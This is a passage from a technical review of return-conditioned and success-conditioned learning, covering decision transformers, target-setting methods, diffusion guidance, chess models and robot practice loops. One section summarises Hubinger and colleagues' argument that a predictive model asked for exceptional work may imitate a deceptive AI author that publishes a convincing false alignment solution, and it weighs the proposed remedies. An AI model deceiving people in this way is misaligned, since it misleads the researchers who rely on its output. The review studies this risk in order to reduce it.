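Value learning also did much better on the AntMaze tasks, where a robot has to combine parts of different trajectories to reach its goal. But on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, return conditioning beat one value-based method and roughly matched another. Value learning improved when given 5,000 expert trajectories. Return conditioning therefore suits small sets of good demonstrations better than large sets of aimless behaviour.

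### What networks do past the best recorded return

The best-known evidence that a return-conditioned model can outperform its training data comes from Seaquest. When Chen and colleagues requested a return higher than any in the data, the decision transformer beat the best recorded episode. They conclude that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

This is weak evidence that the request itself produced the gain. With a target of 1,450 points, the decision transformer averaged 1,129 over three training runs. Behaviour cloning, which takes no target, averaged 969, and the scores of both methods varied between runs by more than 100 points. Behaviour cloning also scored well above the data's maximum return, as inferred from Chen and colleagues' settings, so the comparison with the best recorded episode may be unreliable. For HalfCheetah, a simulated robot, Chen and colleagues set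 the target to half of expert performance because its datasets contained relatively low returns.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested high targets more systematically, comparing the decision transformer with the two-layer network of Emmons and colleagues. On data from a two-legged robot, the achieved return generally rose with the target up to about the best return in the data. Past that point, the decision transformer's return levelled off. The two-layer network's return also stayed steady on the datasets with plenty of good trajectories, but it collapsed on the dataset where most returns were low.

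Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the decision transformer's performance levels off because the return is a separate token, and the attention layers can give it little weight when it is unfamiliar. To test this, they merged the return and the state into one token, so that the model could not disregard the return without also disregarding the state. The modified transformer followed its target more closely, and its performance fell quickly once the target was outside the range of the data.

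If requesting an impossible return doesn't change a model's behaviour, requesting a reasonable one may not either. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* reports that several variants of the decision transformer behaved almost the same on HalfCheetah whatever return the user requested. Steady performance on requests above the data's maximum is therefore reassuring only if the achieved return rises with the requested return below that maximum.

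### Training on targets that are deliberately too high

Nguyen and colleagues propose a remedy that teaches the network what to do with excessive requests. They take the trajectories in the top 5% by return and add a random amount to all their return labels, so that each episode's label is at least the highest return in the data. The network then has to predict the original actions from these inflated labels. For the two-layer network, the extra loss is the average of

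(a_t − π(s_t, inflated target))²,

where a_t is the recorded action. They add this to the ordinary loss with equal weight, and also sample high-return trajectories more often during training.

Together, these changes raised the two-layer network's average score on nine D4RL datasets from 64.6 to 76.5 when the target was expert performance. CQL averaged 80.6. Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from two HalfCheetah datasets, where the original network had collapsed. On one of these, the new training raised its score from −0.4, slightly worse than random play, to 40.4. The decision transformer benefited only from sampling good trajectories more often, which raised its average from 66.7 to 71.9.

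This training makes the network respond to an impossible request roughly as if it had cloned the top 5% of the data. That prevents a collapse but does not make the request achievable. It also does not correct for luck. In the running example, the top 5% of the log contains only winning gambles, so the network would gamble when asked for a return of 12.

A simpler alternative is to cap the target at the highest return in the data. Nguyen and colleagues found that this maximum was the best of the targets they tested on two datasets, but 80% of the maximum worked better on a third. Their method matched or beat the best of these results without tuning. They leave open whether return conditioning can generalise strongly beyond its data.

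### Choosing a supported target in every state

At the junction in the earlier example, the data supported a target of 1, but the program kept requesting 0. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) correct this in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* Instead of subtracting each reward from the previous target, their method, R²CSL, requests the highest return-to-go that the data support from the current state and step. In the example, it requests 0 at A and 1 at the junction. It succeeds half the time, because both first actions have only ever returned 0, so requesting 0 at A doesn't favor the action that leads to the junction. Liu and colleagues prove that an extended version, which takes more steps into account, can find the best policy the data support.

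In large tasks, few states occur twice, so a second network has to estimate the highest supported return. Liu and colleagues train it by quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile of the returns from each state. In a maze where 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, the 95th percentile worked but the 85th did not. When only 1% reached the goal, the 99th percentile worked but the 90th did not. The percentile has to be high enough to fall among the good returns, but a very high one is more sensitive to a few unusual episodes.

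On nine D4RL datasets, the method averaged 66.9 with a two-layer policy network. With a fixed target, the same kind of network averaged between 54.5 and 58.2, depending on which of three targets was used. Choosing the best of the three for each dataset would have given 65.2, so most of the gain comes from setting the target automatically, without trials. On two medium-sized AntMaze tasks, where joining trajectories matters most, the method scored 0.4 and 0.5 out of 100.

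Liu and colleagues also prove that requesting the highest supported return is at least as good as requesting any target updated by the usual subtraction. This can hold only when outcomes don't depend on chance. In the running example, the highest supported return is 10, and requesting it leads the policy to gamble.

### Tying the requested return to a value function

*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proposes Q-ALIGN DT, which uses a learned value function Q(s, a) to make higher requests lead to better actions. During training, the method compares the actions that the model predicts for two targets, R and R + δ, where δ is a random positive or negative number. If the higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, the model incurs a penalty equal to the difference:

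|Q(s, a_δ) − Q(s, a)|.

The penalty is zero when the two actions are in the right order. Training also includes the usual loss for predicting recorded actions, which keeps the model close to the data.

The value function trains alongside the model. It estimates a state's value using the action the model would take there with a raised target. Without the increase, the value function would mostly describe the behaviour policy and give little guidance about better behaviour. A larger increase brings its estimates closer to the value of the best policy the data support, but can make training unstable.

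The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the model's action approaches the one with the highest estimated value as the requested return grows without limit. In the running example, if the value estimates are accurate, requesting an impossible return of 12 would lead the model to choose Skilled, which returns 8 on average.

| Method | Average score, nine D4RL datasets | Typical gap between requested and achieved score |
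|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
| QT, which also uses a value function | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |

The last column gives the root mean squared gap over targets spanning the full D4RL return scale, including levels that some datasets barely cover. QT scores well but tends to pursue high value whatever return the user requests. On the two medium AntMaze tasks, Q-ALIGN DT scored 85.6 and 76.2, compared with 4.3 and 1.2 for the decision transformer.

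The method also gave useful control over a robot's speed. The researchers trained it on ordinary HalfCheetah data, then asked for particular speeds by changing only the requested return. On this new task, its average return was −142, compared with −765 for the decision transformer (0 is ideal).

This remedy has the strongest results of the three, but it depends on a learned value function, whose errors can carry over to the model. For tasks with sparse rewards, such as AntMaze, it also needs extra preparation to get a reliable value function.

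### Strengthening the condition instead of raising it

A user who wants better behaviour can also keep a familiar condition, such as "good", and give it more influence. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, do this with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action over several small steps. One network learns to predict these steps with and without the condition, because training leaves the condition blank 10% of the time.

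At each step, the program combines the two predictions:

step = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional).

The number w is the guidance weight. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions reflects how the probability of "good" changes with the action. Multiplying this difference by w gives the policy

π_w(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × P(good | s, a)^w.

A weight of 0 gives the behaviour policy, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. If "good" means success with probability proportional to the return, as in the earlier calculation, the running example gives:

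| Guidance weight | Steady | Gamble | Skilled | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 5.84 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 6.27 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.001 | 0.41 | 6.82 |
| 10 | 0.25 | under 0.001 | 0.75 | 7.49 |

Raising the target to 10 leads the policy to gamble. Raising the weight w instead makes gambling rarer, because P(good | s, a) averages over luck and a higher weight therefore favours actions that succeed reliably. The resulting policy is the same as the one from KL-penalised training with the logarithm of the success probability as the reward and λ = 1/w. Frans and colleagues prove that if the probability of "good" rises with an action's advantage, the exact policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy at any weight.

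The developer can try many weights with one trained network, while most methods that balance reward against closeness to the data need a new training run for each setting. Frans and colleagues report that performance rose with the weight until it diverged at high values. On tasks where the condition was a goal to reach, guidance sometimes doubled the success rate without a value function. For tasks with general rewards, they used a value function to label actions as good if their advantage was zero or higher.

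With that label, the theory predicts no benefit from a higher weight, because each action's probability of being good is either 1 or 0, and raising either number to a positive power doesn't change it. Frans and colleagues nevertheless found that changing the weight helped, perhaps because a trained network blurs the boundary between good and bad actions.

Guidance also weakens the limit on hidden harms. Ordinary conditioning in the running example can at most double an action's probability, but a guidance weight of 10 makes Skilled more than seven times as likely. When calculated exactly, guidance never produces an action that the behaviour policy never takes, but in a trained diffusion model a large weight can push the output away from all recorded actions.

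### A procedure for setting the target

These results suggest the following procedure for a numerical target:

1. Plot the returns in the data, using episodes with similar starting conditions. Note the highest return and how many episodes come close to it. If only a few do, start lower, for instance at the 95th percentile. In a dataset of 1,000 episodes, 50 lie above that level.
2. Check whether the top returns came from luck. If they did, replace the return labels with averages, as ESPER does, before choosing a target.
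3. Plot achieved against requested returns, for targets from the median return to slightly above the maximum. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* used 30 runs per target. Choose the target with the highest achieved return, and test it again on new episodes, because the best of several noisy averages is usually an overestimate.
4. Go further above the maximum only if the achieved return is still rising there. Increase the target in small steps, and stop when the curve flattens or falls.
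5. Check the remaining target during the episodes. If early rewards are lower than expected, subtraction can leave a target that the data do not support from the current state. The program can then replace it with an estimate of the highest supported return, provided that luck has little effect.
6. Compare the result with percentile cloning. If cloning does as well, the target adds nothing at high returns.

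Developers who cannot run trials, for example because a failure would injure a patient, can keep the target at a return the data cover well and use conservative training to protect against mistakes. If the best well-covered return is not good enough, they should find out what the data lack. A value function can join good parts of different trajectories, but if the necessary actions do not appear in any trajectory, the developers need new data.

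## Asking a language model for better work than it was trained on

To request more than the data contain from a robot controller, a user types a larger number. With text, there may be no larger number to type. A model trained with five quality labels has nothing above "high". Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, study Maia-2, a chess network that predicts how people of a given strength would move. It accepts 11 rating categories, the highest of which is "at least 2000", so a user cannot ask it for a grandmaster in particular. (On the Elo scale that chess players use, a lead of 400 points means scoring about 91% against the weaker player.)

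A user can still prompt for something outside the training data in other ways. The prompt can describe an author or a result that never existed, such as a proof by the greatest mathematician of the 23rd century. It can also attach a familiar label such as "high" to a task where no training text earned that label, for example a problem that nobody in the data solved.

### Four possible responses

A request in words works by changing which sources of text are likely:

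P(text | request) = Σ_source P(source | request) × P(text | source, request).

A source is whoever or whatever wrote the text, such as a professor, a student or a program. If the data contain many texts that fit the request, their authors dominate the sum. If no text fits, the data do not settle what the model should write. Suppose a prompt introduces a design, by the best engineer who ever lived, that halves the cost of turning seawater into drinking water. The model could respond in at least four ways:

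- It could imitate the best available work, and produce a design about as good as the best ones in its training data.
- It could copy the surface marks of quality, such as a confident tone, equations and a long list of references, and attach them to an ordinary design.
- It could combine skills that no single author had, such as one author's knowledge of membranes and another's knowledge of pumps.
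- It could infer an unusual source. Claims like this one often come from advertisements and novels, and might come from an AI system.

Someone who knows little about desalination would struggle to tell these responses apart by reading them. The useful evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers.

### When the likeliest author is an AI system

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explains why an unusual source could be dangerous. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever its data collection would pick up, as one might predict what a camera will show. A prompt conditions the predictor on certain text existing, and the predictor continues that text according to the kinds of world most likely to have produced it.

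The main example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players were almost certainly exceptional humans, but by 2022, if the game was strong enough, at least one player was almost certainly a computer. The same shift happens in any field where AI systems overtake people.

Some invented numbers show how sharp the shift can be. Suppose 1% of articles have an AI author. Humans write an article of the requested quality once in 10 million attempts, and AI systems once in 10,000. The probability of an AI author, given that quality, is

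0.01 × 10⁻⁴ / (0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 91%.

For an article of ordinary quality, which both kinds of author write equally often, it stays at 1%.

An AI author may be harmless, but it may also be deceptive. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if a user asks for a full solution to the AI alignment problem (making AI systems pursue what people intend), a deceptive system may be one of the likelier authors, because it would have a reason to publish a convincing false solution. The model can give such an author some probability even if none appears in the training data, as long as it has learned the concept. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who does their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and whose advice nobody should trust. Jermyn, a co-author, had raised a similar worry about rare, highly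 capable authors in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

If this is right, whether it is safe to ask a model for future research depends on how likely misaligned systems are to exist by then. Conditioning would fail when they are likely, which is when people most need it.

### Proposed remedies

Hubinger and colleagues examine eight remedies and find limits to all of them:

- Accept only proofs that a machine can check. Most useful outputs have no formal test, and a person who reads one could still be manipulated.
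- Describe a world with less AI, for instance one where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories.
- Train only on data from before powerful AI, and ask only about that period. This gives up recent data and any prediction of the future.
- Describe a world whose AI developers use safer methods. The user then has to know which methods are safer.
- Ask the model how to prompt it. Human progress on this narrower problem is more plausible than a full solution to alignment, but the user still has to trust the answer.
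- Split the project into short pieces and run them in parallel. The pieces cannot build on one another, because a year of research that appears overnight is even harder to explain by human effort. If each run independently has probability p of imitating a deceptive system, one such run will turn up in about 1/p attempts.
- Remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns never to predict it. A few missed documents would spoil the lesson, and an AI system could also work through human writers.
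- Ask for less.

Describing a safer world in the prompt helps only up to a point, because a malign system could have faked the evidence for that world. Suppose the model assigns probability b to a malign system that already exists and could fake any evidence the prompt mentions, and let p be the probability that the same evidence arises honestly. When b and p are both small, the probability that the evidence is fake is about b/(b + p). If b is 1 in 1,000 and p is 1 in 10,000, this is 91%. Each impressive detail the user adds to the prompt lowers p but not b, which makes it more likely that the evidence is fake.

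Asking for less is the most practical of the eight remedies. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a developer write a series of requests, from ordinary to very unlikely, measure the quality of each output, and stop when quality no longer rises. This is the text equivalent of plotting achieved returns against requested returns. A request beyond what the model can do adds risk without improving the output. Even with all the other remedies in place, Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to reach at most what some conceivable group of humans could produce.

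### Objections to the argument

The argument depends on a model working out where a text came from, and the paper's trials with GPT-3.5 give mixed support for this. When asked to write an article headed "The future of AI", the model ended by stating that an AI writer had written it. But its fine-tuning may have taught it to describe itself as an AI, and when asked for the author at the start, it named "Sophia". When asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, which looks like sensible reasoning about sources. Yet it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

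There is better evidence that models estimate an author's skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a probe on a chess-playing language model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and did so significantly better than the same probe on an untrained network. The model apparently learned to estimate skill because this helps it predict the next move. Estimating skill from a game is much easier than explaining how an impossible document came to exist, so the result supports only part of the assumption.

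Another objection is that most texts claiming a historic breakthrough are mistaken, exaggerated or fictional, and these dull explanations are more common than sinister ones. When GPT-3.5 received only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When the title also named a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it generated an introduction announcing a full solution, but the published excerpt doesn't contain one. This looks more like imitation of a research report's surface features than better research. Hubinger and colleagues consider fiction and parody a minor problem that can be solved by adding evidence to the prompt, such as news coverage and signed endorsements. But by the calculation above, that evidence also makes a faked breakthrough relatively more likely.

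The model could also predict text from a different present, in which alignment research is further along. The authors acknowledge that this could limit how strange the model's explanations become. They are also unsure whether models can still be described as predictors after further training by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes what a model writes for reasons other than prediction.

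The argument is weaker for trained quality labels. If developers label a known set of documents "high", those documents define the label, and the developers can check who wrote them. The worry applies mainly to prompts that describe something no document matched.

### Chess models that take a rating

Chess is a good place to look for responses better than the training data because ratings measure a player's skill and engines can check the moves. But putting a rating or a compliment in the prompt may have no effect. The language models in *ChessGPT* (2023) played about the same whatever Elo rating appeared in the prompt.

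*CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) explains a similar failure in the chess transformer of the same name, which follows plain English descriptions of playing style. An early version scored between 1765 and 1836 Elo with eight prompts asking for strong play, between 1778 and 1839 with eight asking for weak play, and 1828 with no prompt. Every described player in the training data had a rating of at least 2200, so the data never paired a description with weak play. No training example connected the words "strong" and "weak" to better or worse moves.

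Ratings work better when the data cover a wide range of players. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, balanced across rating levels. They represent a rating k by mixing a "weak" vector, for 500 Elo, with a "strong" one, for 3000:

e_k = γ e_weak + (1 − γ) e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

A rating of 1750 is an equal mixture of the two vectors. Unlike a category, this formula also accepts ratings off the scale. A request for 3500 gives −0.2 times the weak vector plus 1.2 times the strong one, which is outside the range between them. The formula doesn't show how the network would play with that input. The strongest version without search used a requested rating of 2500, which is inside the range.

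They also ran 7,483 games against people on the chess site Lichess. With a small amount of tree search, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by 49 Elo on average, much closer than without search. At a rating of 2500, search made the match nearly perfect. The rating label alone was therefore not enough to reproduce the play of the strongest humans, possibly because they calculate many moves ahead, which a single pass through the network only partly captures.

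A label can nevertheless change more than style, including how a model computes the same move. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) examines positions where the best-scoring move is the same fork, an attack on two pieces at once, at every requested rating. As the rating rose, the layers responsible for the choice were deeper in the network on average, at all 18 steps and for forks by four kinds of piece.

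Jiao and colleagues asked whether requesting a low rating removes knowledge from Maia-2 or only changes how the network uses it. They collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the requested rating. They then retrained only the output layer to choose the best move, with a separate version for each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%.

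So a network told to play badly can use only a small part of its skill. This doesn't show that it has unused skill when told to play at its top rating, "at least 2000". Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 already solves at that rating, and trained the output layer on those solutions. Their result is consistent with a network that imitates whichever level of play the user selects, up to the best in its data.

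### Style without strength

CHSM8 also shows that a network can copy the style of good play without playing well. Badanin strengthened its response to prompts with a second round of training, which made each game more likely under its own description than under another game's. Style prompts then worked very well. The network castled queenside in 94% of games when prompted to, compared with 13% without a prompt.

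When prompted to attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material, however, the network fell from 1797 Elo to 1647. Before the second round of training, the same prompt lowered its rating by only 40 points. Players in the training data who sacrificed material did not lose more often, and they won 53.8% of their games. Presumably many of them had calculated that the attack would work. The network plays without search, and its speculative sacrifices lose against an accurate engine. Badanin points out that the drop in rating can't distinguish faithful attacking play from bad play, but either way the prompt made the network's games look brilliant while making its moves worse.

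Imitating a famous player adds little strength either. Badanin trained one network on games by strong players and then fine-tuned it on the online games of Magnus Carlsen, one of the best players in history. It scored 1890 before the fine-tuning and 1903 afterwards, a difference smaller than the measurement error. With its weights fixed, CHSM8 matched a top player's actual moves 55.5% of the time when the prompt named that player and 53.7% when it named a different top player. The name does change the moves, but it can't make a network of this size play as well as the player.

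### Doing better than the authors without asking

Models can outperform everyone they imitate, even when nobody asks them to. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess transformers only on games between players below a maximum rating, without giving the models any ratings. The model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

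They did so only at low temperature. Temperature controls how randomly a model samples its output, and near zero the model almost always plays its most probable move. Suppose many players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad ones. A model that samples from their combined distribution also plays the best move 40% of the time. A model that always plays the most common move is in effect taking a vote among the players, and it plays the best move every time because that move gets 40% of the votes and each bad one gets only 10%.

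Exact imitation cannot produce better work than the model was trained on, because a behaviour clone earns only the average reward of the players it imitates if they all face the same positions equally often.

Voting also fails when players make the same mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors added. They stress that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

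Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested whether models can combine knowledge from different experts. They invented a large network of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. When experts shared misconceptions but wrote mostly about their own fields, the model could still answer almost every question correctly, because the experts who knew a subject wrote most of the text about it.

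The hardest questions needed two facts that no single expert knew. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born, when one expert knew who founded the company and another knew where that person was born. After training on 80,000 two-step examples, each within one expert's field, the model correctly answered 34% of the questions that crossed fields, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate fact raised it above 60%.

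This experiment is direct evidence that a model can combine skills that no single author had. To do so, the model needed practice at combining facts and room to write down the steps. The prompts didn't include a quality label or name a superhuman author, so the experiment doesn't show whether asking for better work would have helped.

### Labels on tasks with checkable answers

The closest evidence for ordinary language models comes from quality labels. In their main test, Cui and colleagues labelled only maths and code documents, but supplied labels on every benchmark. Scores rose from 40.4 to 42.7 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 19.6 to 24.4 on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The labels may also help in subjects where no documents were labelled, although both tests include some maths and the label on a general question might help for some other reason.

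Superficial features can carry over too. For example, long function names came with the "high" label on code. The written feedback that Luo and colleagues tested, like Maia-2's ratings, lowered performance far more easily than it raised it.

None of these experiments measures how a model responds to a request for a level above its training range. They also don't test whether a request for exceptional work leads a model to imitate an AI author, so the evidence for that response is still a few trials with GPT-3.5. For a fairer test, researchers could train a chess model on games by people rated up to 2800 and by engines rated above that, with ratings as the only labels, and then request 3200 in positions where people and engines prefer different moves. A second model would get written descriptions of how engines play instead of engine games. If it also chose the engines' moves, it would be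 inferring a source that it had only read about, as Hubinger and colleagues fear.

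## Collecting new data and raising the target

A policy trained on a fixed dataset depends on the behaviour in that dataset, but an agent that keeps practising can add to its own data. A program conditions the policy on a target return slightly above recent results, runs the agent, labels each new episode with the return it actually earned, retrains the network, and repeats. Many attempts miss the target, but the better ones become examples for the next round.

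The loop needs some variation in behaviour, because the network would learn nothing new from exact copies of old episodes. The variation comes from randomness in the agent's choice of actions and from the network's predictions in unfamiliar situations.

### Exploratory commands

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a few episodes of random actions. Srivastava and colleagues keep a fixed number of the best episodes so far and train the network on those. Their program then chooses exploratory commands, which are requests meant to produce useful new data:

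1. Take a set number of the highest-return episodes in the store.
2. Set the horizon to their average length.
3. Draw the desired return at random between M and M + S, where M is the average return of these episodes and S is their standard deviation.

If the five best episodes returned 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, the program requests returns between 100 and about 114. If the agent then earns 115 and 125, those episodes replace the two worst, and the next requests fall between 114 and about 123. As the best episodes become more alike, their standard deviation S shrinks and the requests stay closer to their average return. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a poor rule for choosing commands can slow learning or stall it. The finished agent may also fail to follow requests for low returns, because the store no longer contains low-return episodes.

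The rule relies on the agent being able to repeat its best results. In the running example, the best episodes are all winning gambles, so M is 10, S is 0, and the program requests 10 every time. The agent then always gambles and averages 2. More practice doesn't correct this, because the one gamble in five that wins keeps refilling the store.

### The online decision transformer

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) train a decision transformer on a fixed dataset, then continue training it as it collects new episodes. The replay buffer starts with the highest-return trajectories from the dataset, and each new episode replaces the oldest one. After every episode, the network takes 300 training steps on data labelled with the returns the agent earned. When the researchers kept the requested returns as labels instead, performance soon levelled off well below the level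 reached with earned returns.

An ordinary decision transformer outputs a single action, which gives little variety. The online version outputs a normal distribution over actions. Training minimises the usual loss, −log π(a | s, g), while keeping entropy, a measure of randomness, at or above a minimum. This minimum applies to the average over K steps rather than to each step. *OnDeFog* (2026), a later extension of the method, explains that this lets the agent explore where mistakes do little harm and stay precise where they matter.

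The program keeps its target fixed at twice an expert's return, for example 7,200 for the one-legged Hopper robot. Zheng and colleagues also tried setting the target to a percentile of the returns in the store, which rises as the agent improves. The fixed target did better, and higher percentiles did better than lower ones.

On eight walking datasets, 200,000 steps of practice raised the online decision transformer's average score from 69.4 to 75.6. The average for IQL, a value-based method, rose only from 74.0 to 74.7. But more than 60% of the online decision transformer's gain came from one Hopper dataset, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5, and its HalfCheetah results barely changed.

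Practice also made the agent less controllable. Before practice, the achieved return rose with the requested return over most of the range that Zheng and colleagues tested. Afterwards, it stopped rising once the requested return passed a very low value, so the agent behaved in much the same way whatever return the user asked for.

A good starting dataset seems to matter. In *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024), an online decision transformer that learned only from data it collected itself did worse than simple methods that predict one step ahead. Its performance dropped quickly as tasks grew from 20 steps to 100.

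### How repeated conditioning becomes reward maximisation

A single round of success conditioning stays close to the behaviour policy, but many rounds can move far away from it. At the extreme, a developer who collects fresh data after every training step is running REINFORCE, and Russo's derivation of this is short. Let R be 1 if an episode succeeds and 0 otherwise, let ρ be the success rate, and let G be the change in the network's weights that would most increase the log-probability of the episode's actions. REINFORCE follows the slope of the success rate, which is

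E[R × G].

Imitating successful episodes follows the average of G over the successes alone, which is

E[G | R = 1] = E[R × G] / ρ.

The two steps point in the same direction and differ only in length, so the loop maximises the success rate directly. In practice, developers often take many training steps on each batch, because collecting and scoring episodes usually takes more resources than extra training.

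With many steps per batch, the loop still approaches reward maximisation, one round at a time. In a one-step task, each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success Q(a) and rescales, so after k rounds

π_k(a) ∝ β(a) × Q(a)^k.

This is the formula for guidance with weight k, so ten rounds have the same effect as a guidance weight of 10. After 20 rounds, the average return in the running example is 7.96, compared with 8 for always choosing Skilled. Each round weakens the implied KL penalty for deviating from the original behaviour, as a higher guidance weight does.

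Brun and Sun prove how quickly this happens when each round is exact. In a one-step task, the success rate after k rounds falls short of the best possible by at most

((1 − D) / D) × E^(−k),

where D is the initial probability of the best action and E is its chance of success divided by that of the second-best. For the running example, D is 0.1 and E is 4/3, so the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.01 after 24 rounds. The policy actually gets there in 17. When two actions are almost equally good, progress is much slower. With Russo's two slot machines, it takes 230 rounds before the policy plays the better machine 99% of the time.

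For tasks with many steps and discounted rewards, Brun and Sun's upper bound on the number of rounds needed grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the remaining shortfall. The exponent depends on the task and can be arbitrarily large, though typical tasks may need far fewer rounds than this bound. Standard planning methods need only about log(1/ε) rounds, but they require accurate values for every action.

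Limited data can also leave a rare action out of one round's episodes. If a policy fitted to those episodes gives the action zero probability, no later round of conditioning can bring it back. Russo notes that the loop has no forced exploration to prevent this. That is one reason the online decision transformer has a minimum entropy.

### When retraining makes the agent worse

Brun and Sun's proof covers an agent with one fixed goal, but an upside-down agent learns to follow many commands from the same pool of episodes, which can undo what it has learned.

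Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, give a simple example. An agent takes one of two actions and ends up in one of two places. Each action leads to its own place 60% of the time and to the other place 40%. The agent is told to reach each place equally often. A perfect agent always chooses the action that matches the requested place and succeeds 60% of the time.

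Suppose we now retrain this perfect agent on its own episodes, each labelled with the place it actually reached. The episodes contain both actions equally often. Among those that reached the left-hand place, 60% used the left-hand action, and the other 40% were attempts to go right that missed. The retrained agent copies this mixture, so its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Further rounds leave it at 52%, and an agent that starts by acting at random also ends up at 52%. More data cannot help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

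Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, explain the general pattern by splitting each round into two steps. The labels ignore which command the agent was following, so training first averages the policies for all commands:

β(a | s) = Σ_c P(c | s) × π(a | s, c).

It then multiplies each action's probability by its chance of achieving the requested outcome. This improves the averaged policy, but the averaging may already have done more harm than the multiplication makes up for. In one of their examples, a single round lowers the reward by 13%, and they prove that in some tasks every further round makes the agent worse. The averaging does no harm when different commands lead the agent through different states, and it can help when all commands call for similar actions.

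If the agent always collects data under the single command to succeed, there are no other commands to average over. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the loop then becomes reward-weighted regression, an older method that does improve the policy.

Averaging is also harmless when each action has only one possible outcome, since an attempt to go right never ends up on the left. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy in any deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions. They also prove that it stays near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For unlimited rounds, they prove near-optimality in two special cases and for a version of the loop that mixes some uniformly random actions into every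 new policy, which closely resembles the online decision transformer. In more random environments, a tiny change in the odds can abruptly change the agent's success rate. All of these results assume unlimited data and a network that fits the data perfectly.

### Advantage labels on real robots

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, run the loop on physical robots at a much larger scale. Their model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of two robot arms. It learns first from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then practises particular tasks, such as folding laundry. The researchers label its actions in four steps:

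1. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step costs 1 point and failure costs many more, so the return-to-go in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.
2. A second, smaller network learns to predict this return from the images and the instruction.
3. The program computes each action's advantage, which is the reward over the next N steps, plus the predicted return after them, minus the return predicted at the start.
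4. The label is "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and "negative" otherwise. Corrections from a human operator always count as positive.

Suppose the second network expects a shirt to take another 400 steps, and 50 steps later it expects another 320. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first estimate. Any luck during those 50 steps also affects the label.

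The model receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before it produces its actions, and in use it normally receives the positive label. Nobody has to raise a numerical target, because the researchers retrain the second network on each round's data. As the robot improves, this network predicts better results, so an action must lead to a better result than before to be labeled positive.

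They ran two rounds on each of three tasks. The baseline in the table is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

| Task | New data per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts | Throughput up by 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts, plus 360 with human corrections | Throughput doubled |
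| Folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up | 600 attempts | 97% success |

Throughput for boxes fell after the first round before it doubled. On two harder tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. The T-shirt results show that the loop can work without human corrections, although people still marked every attempt.

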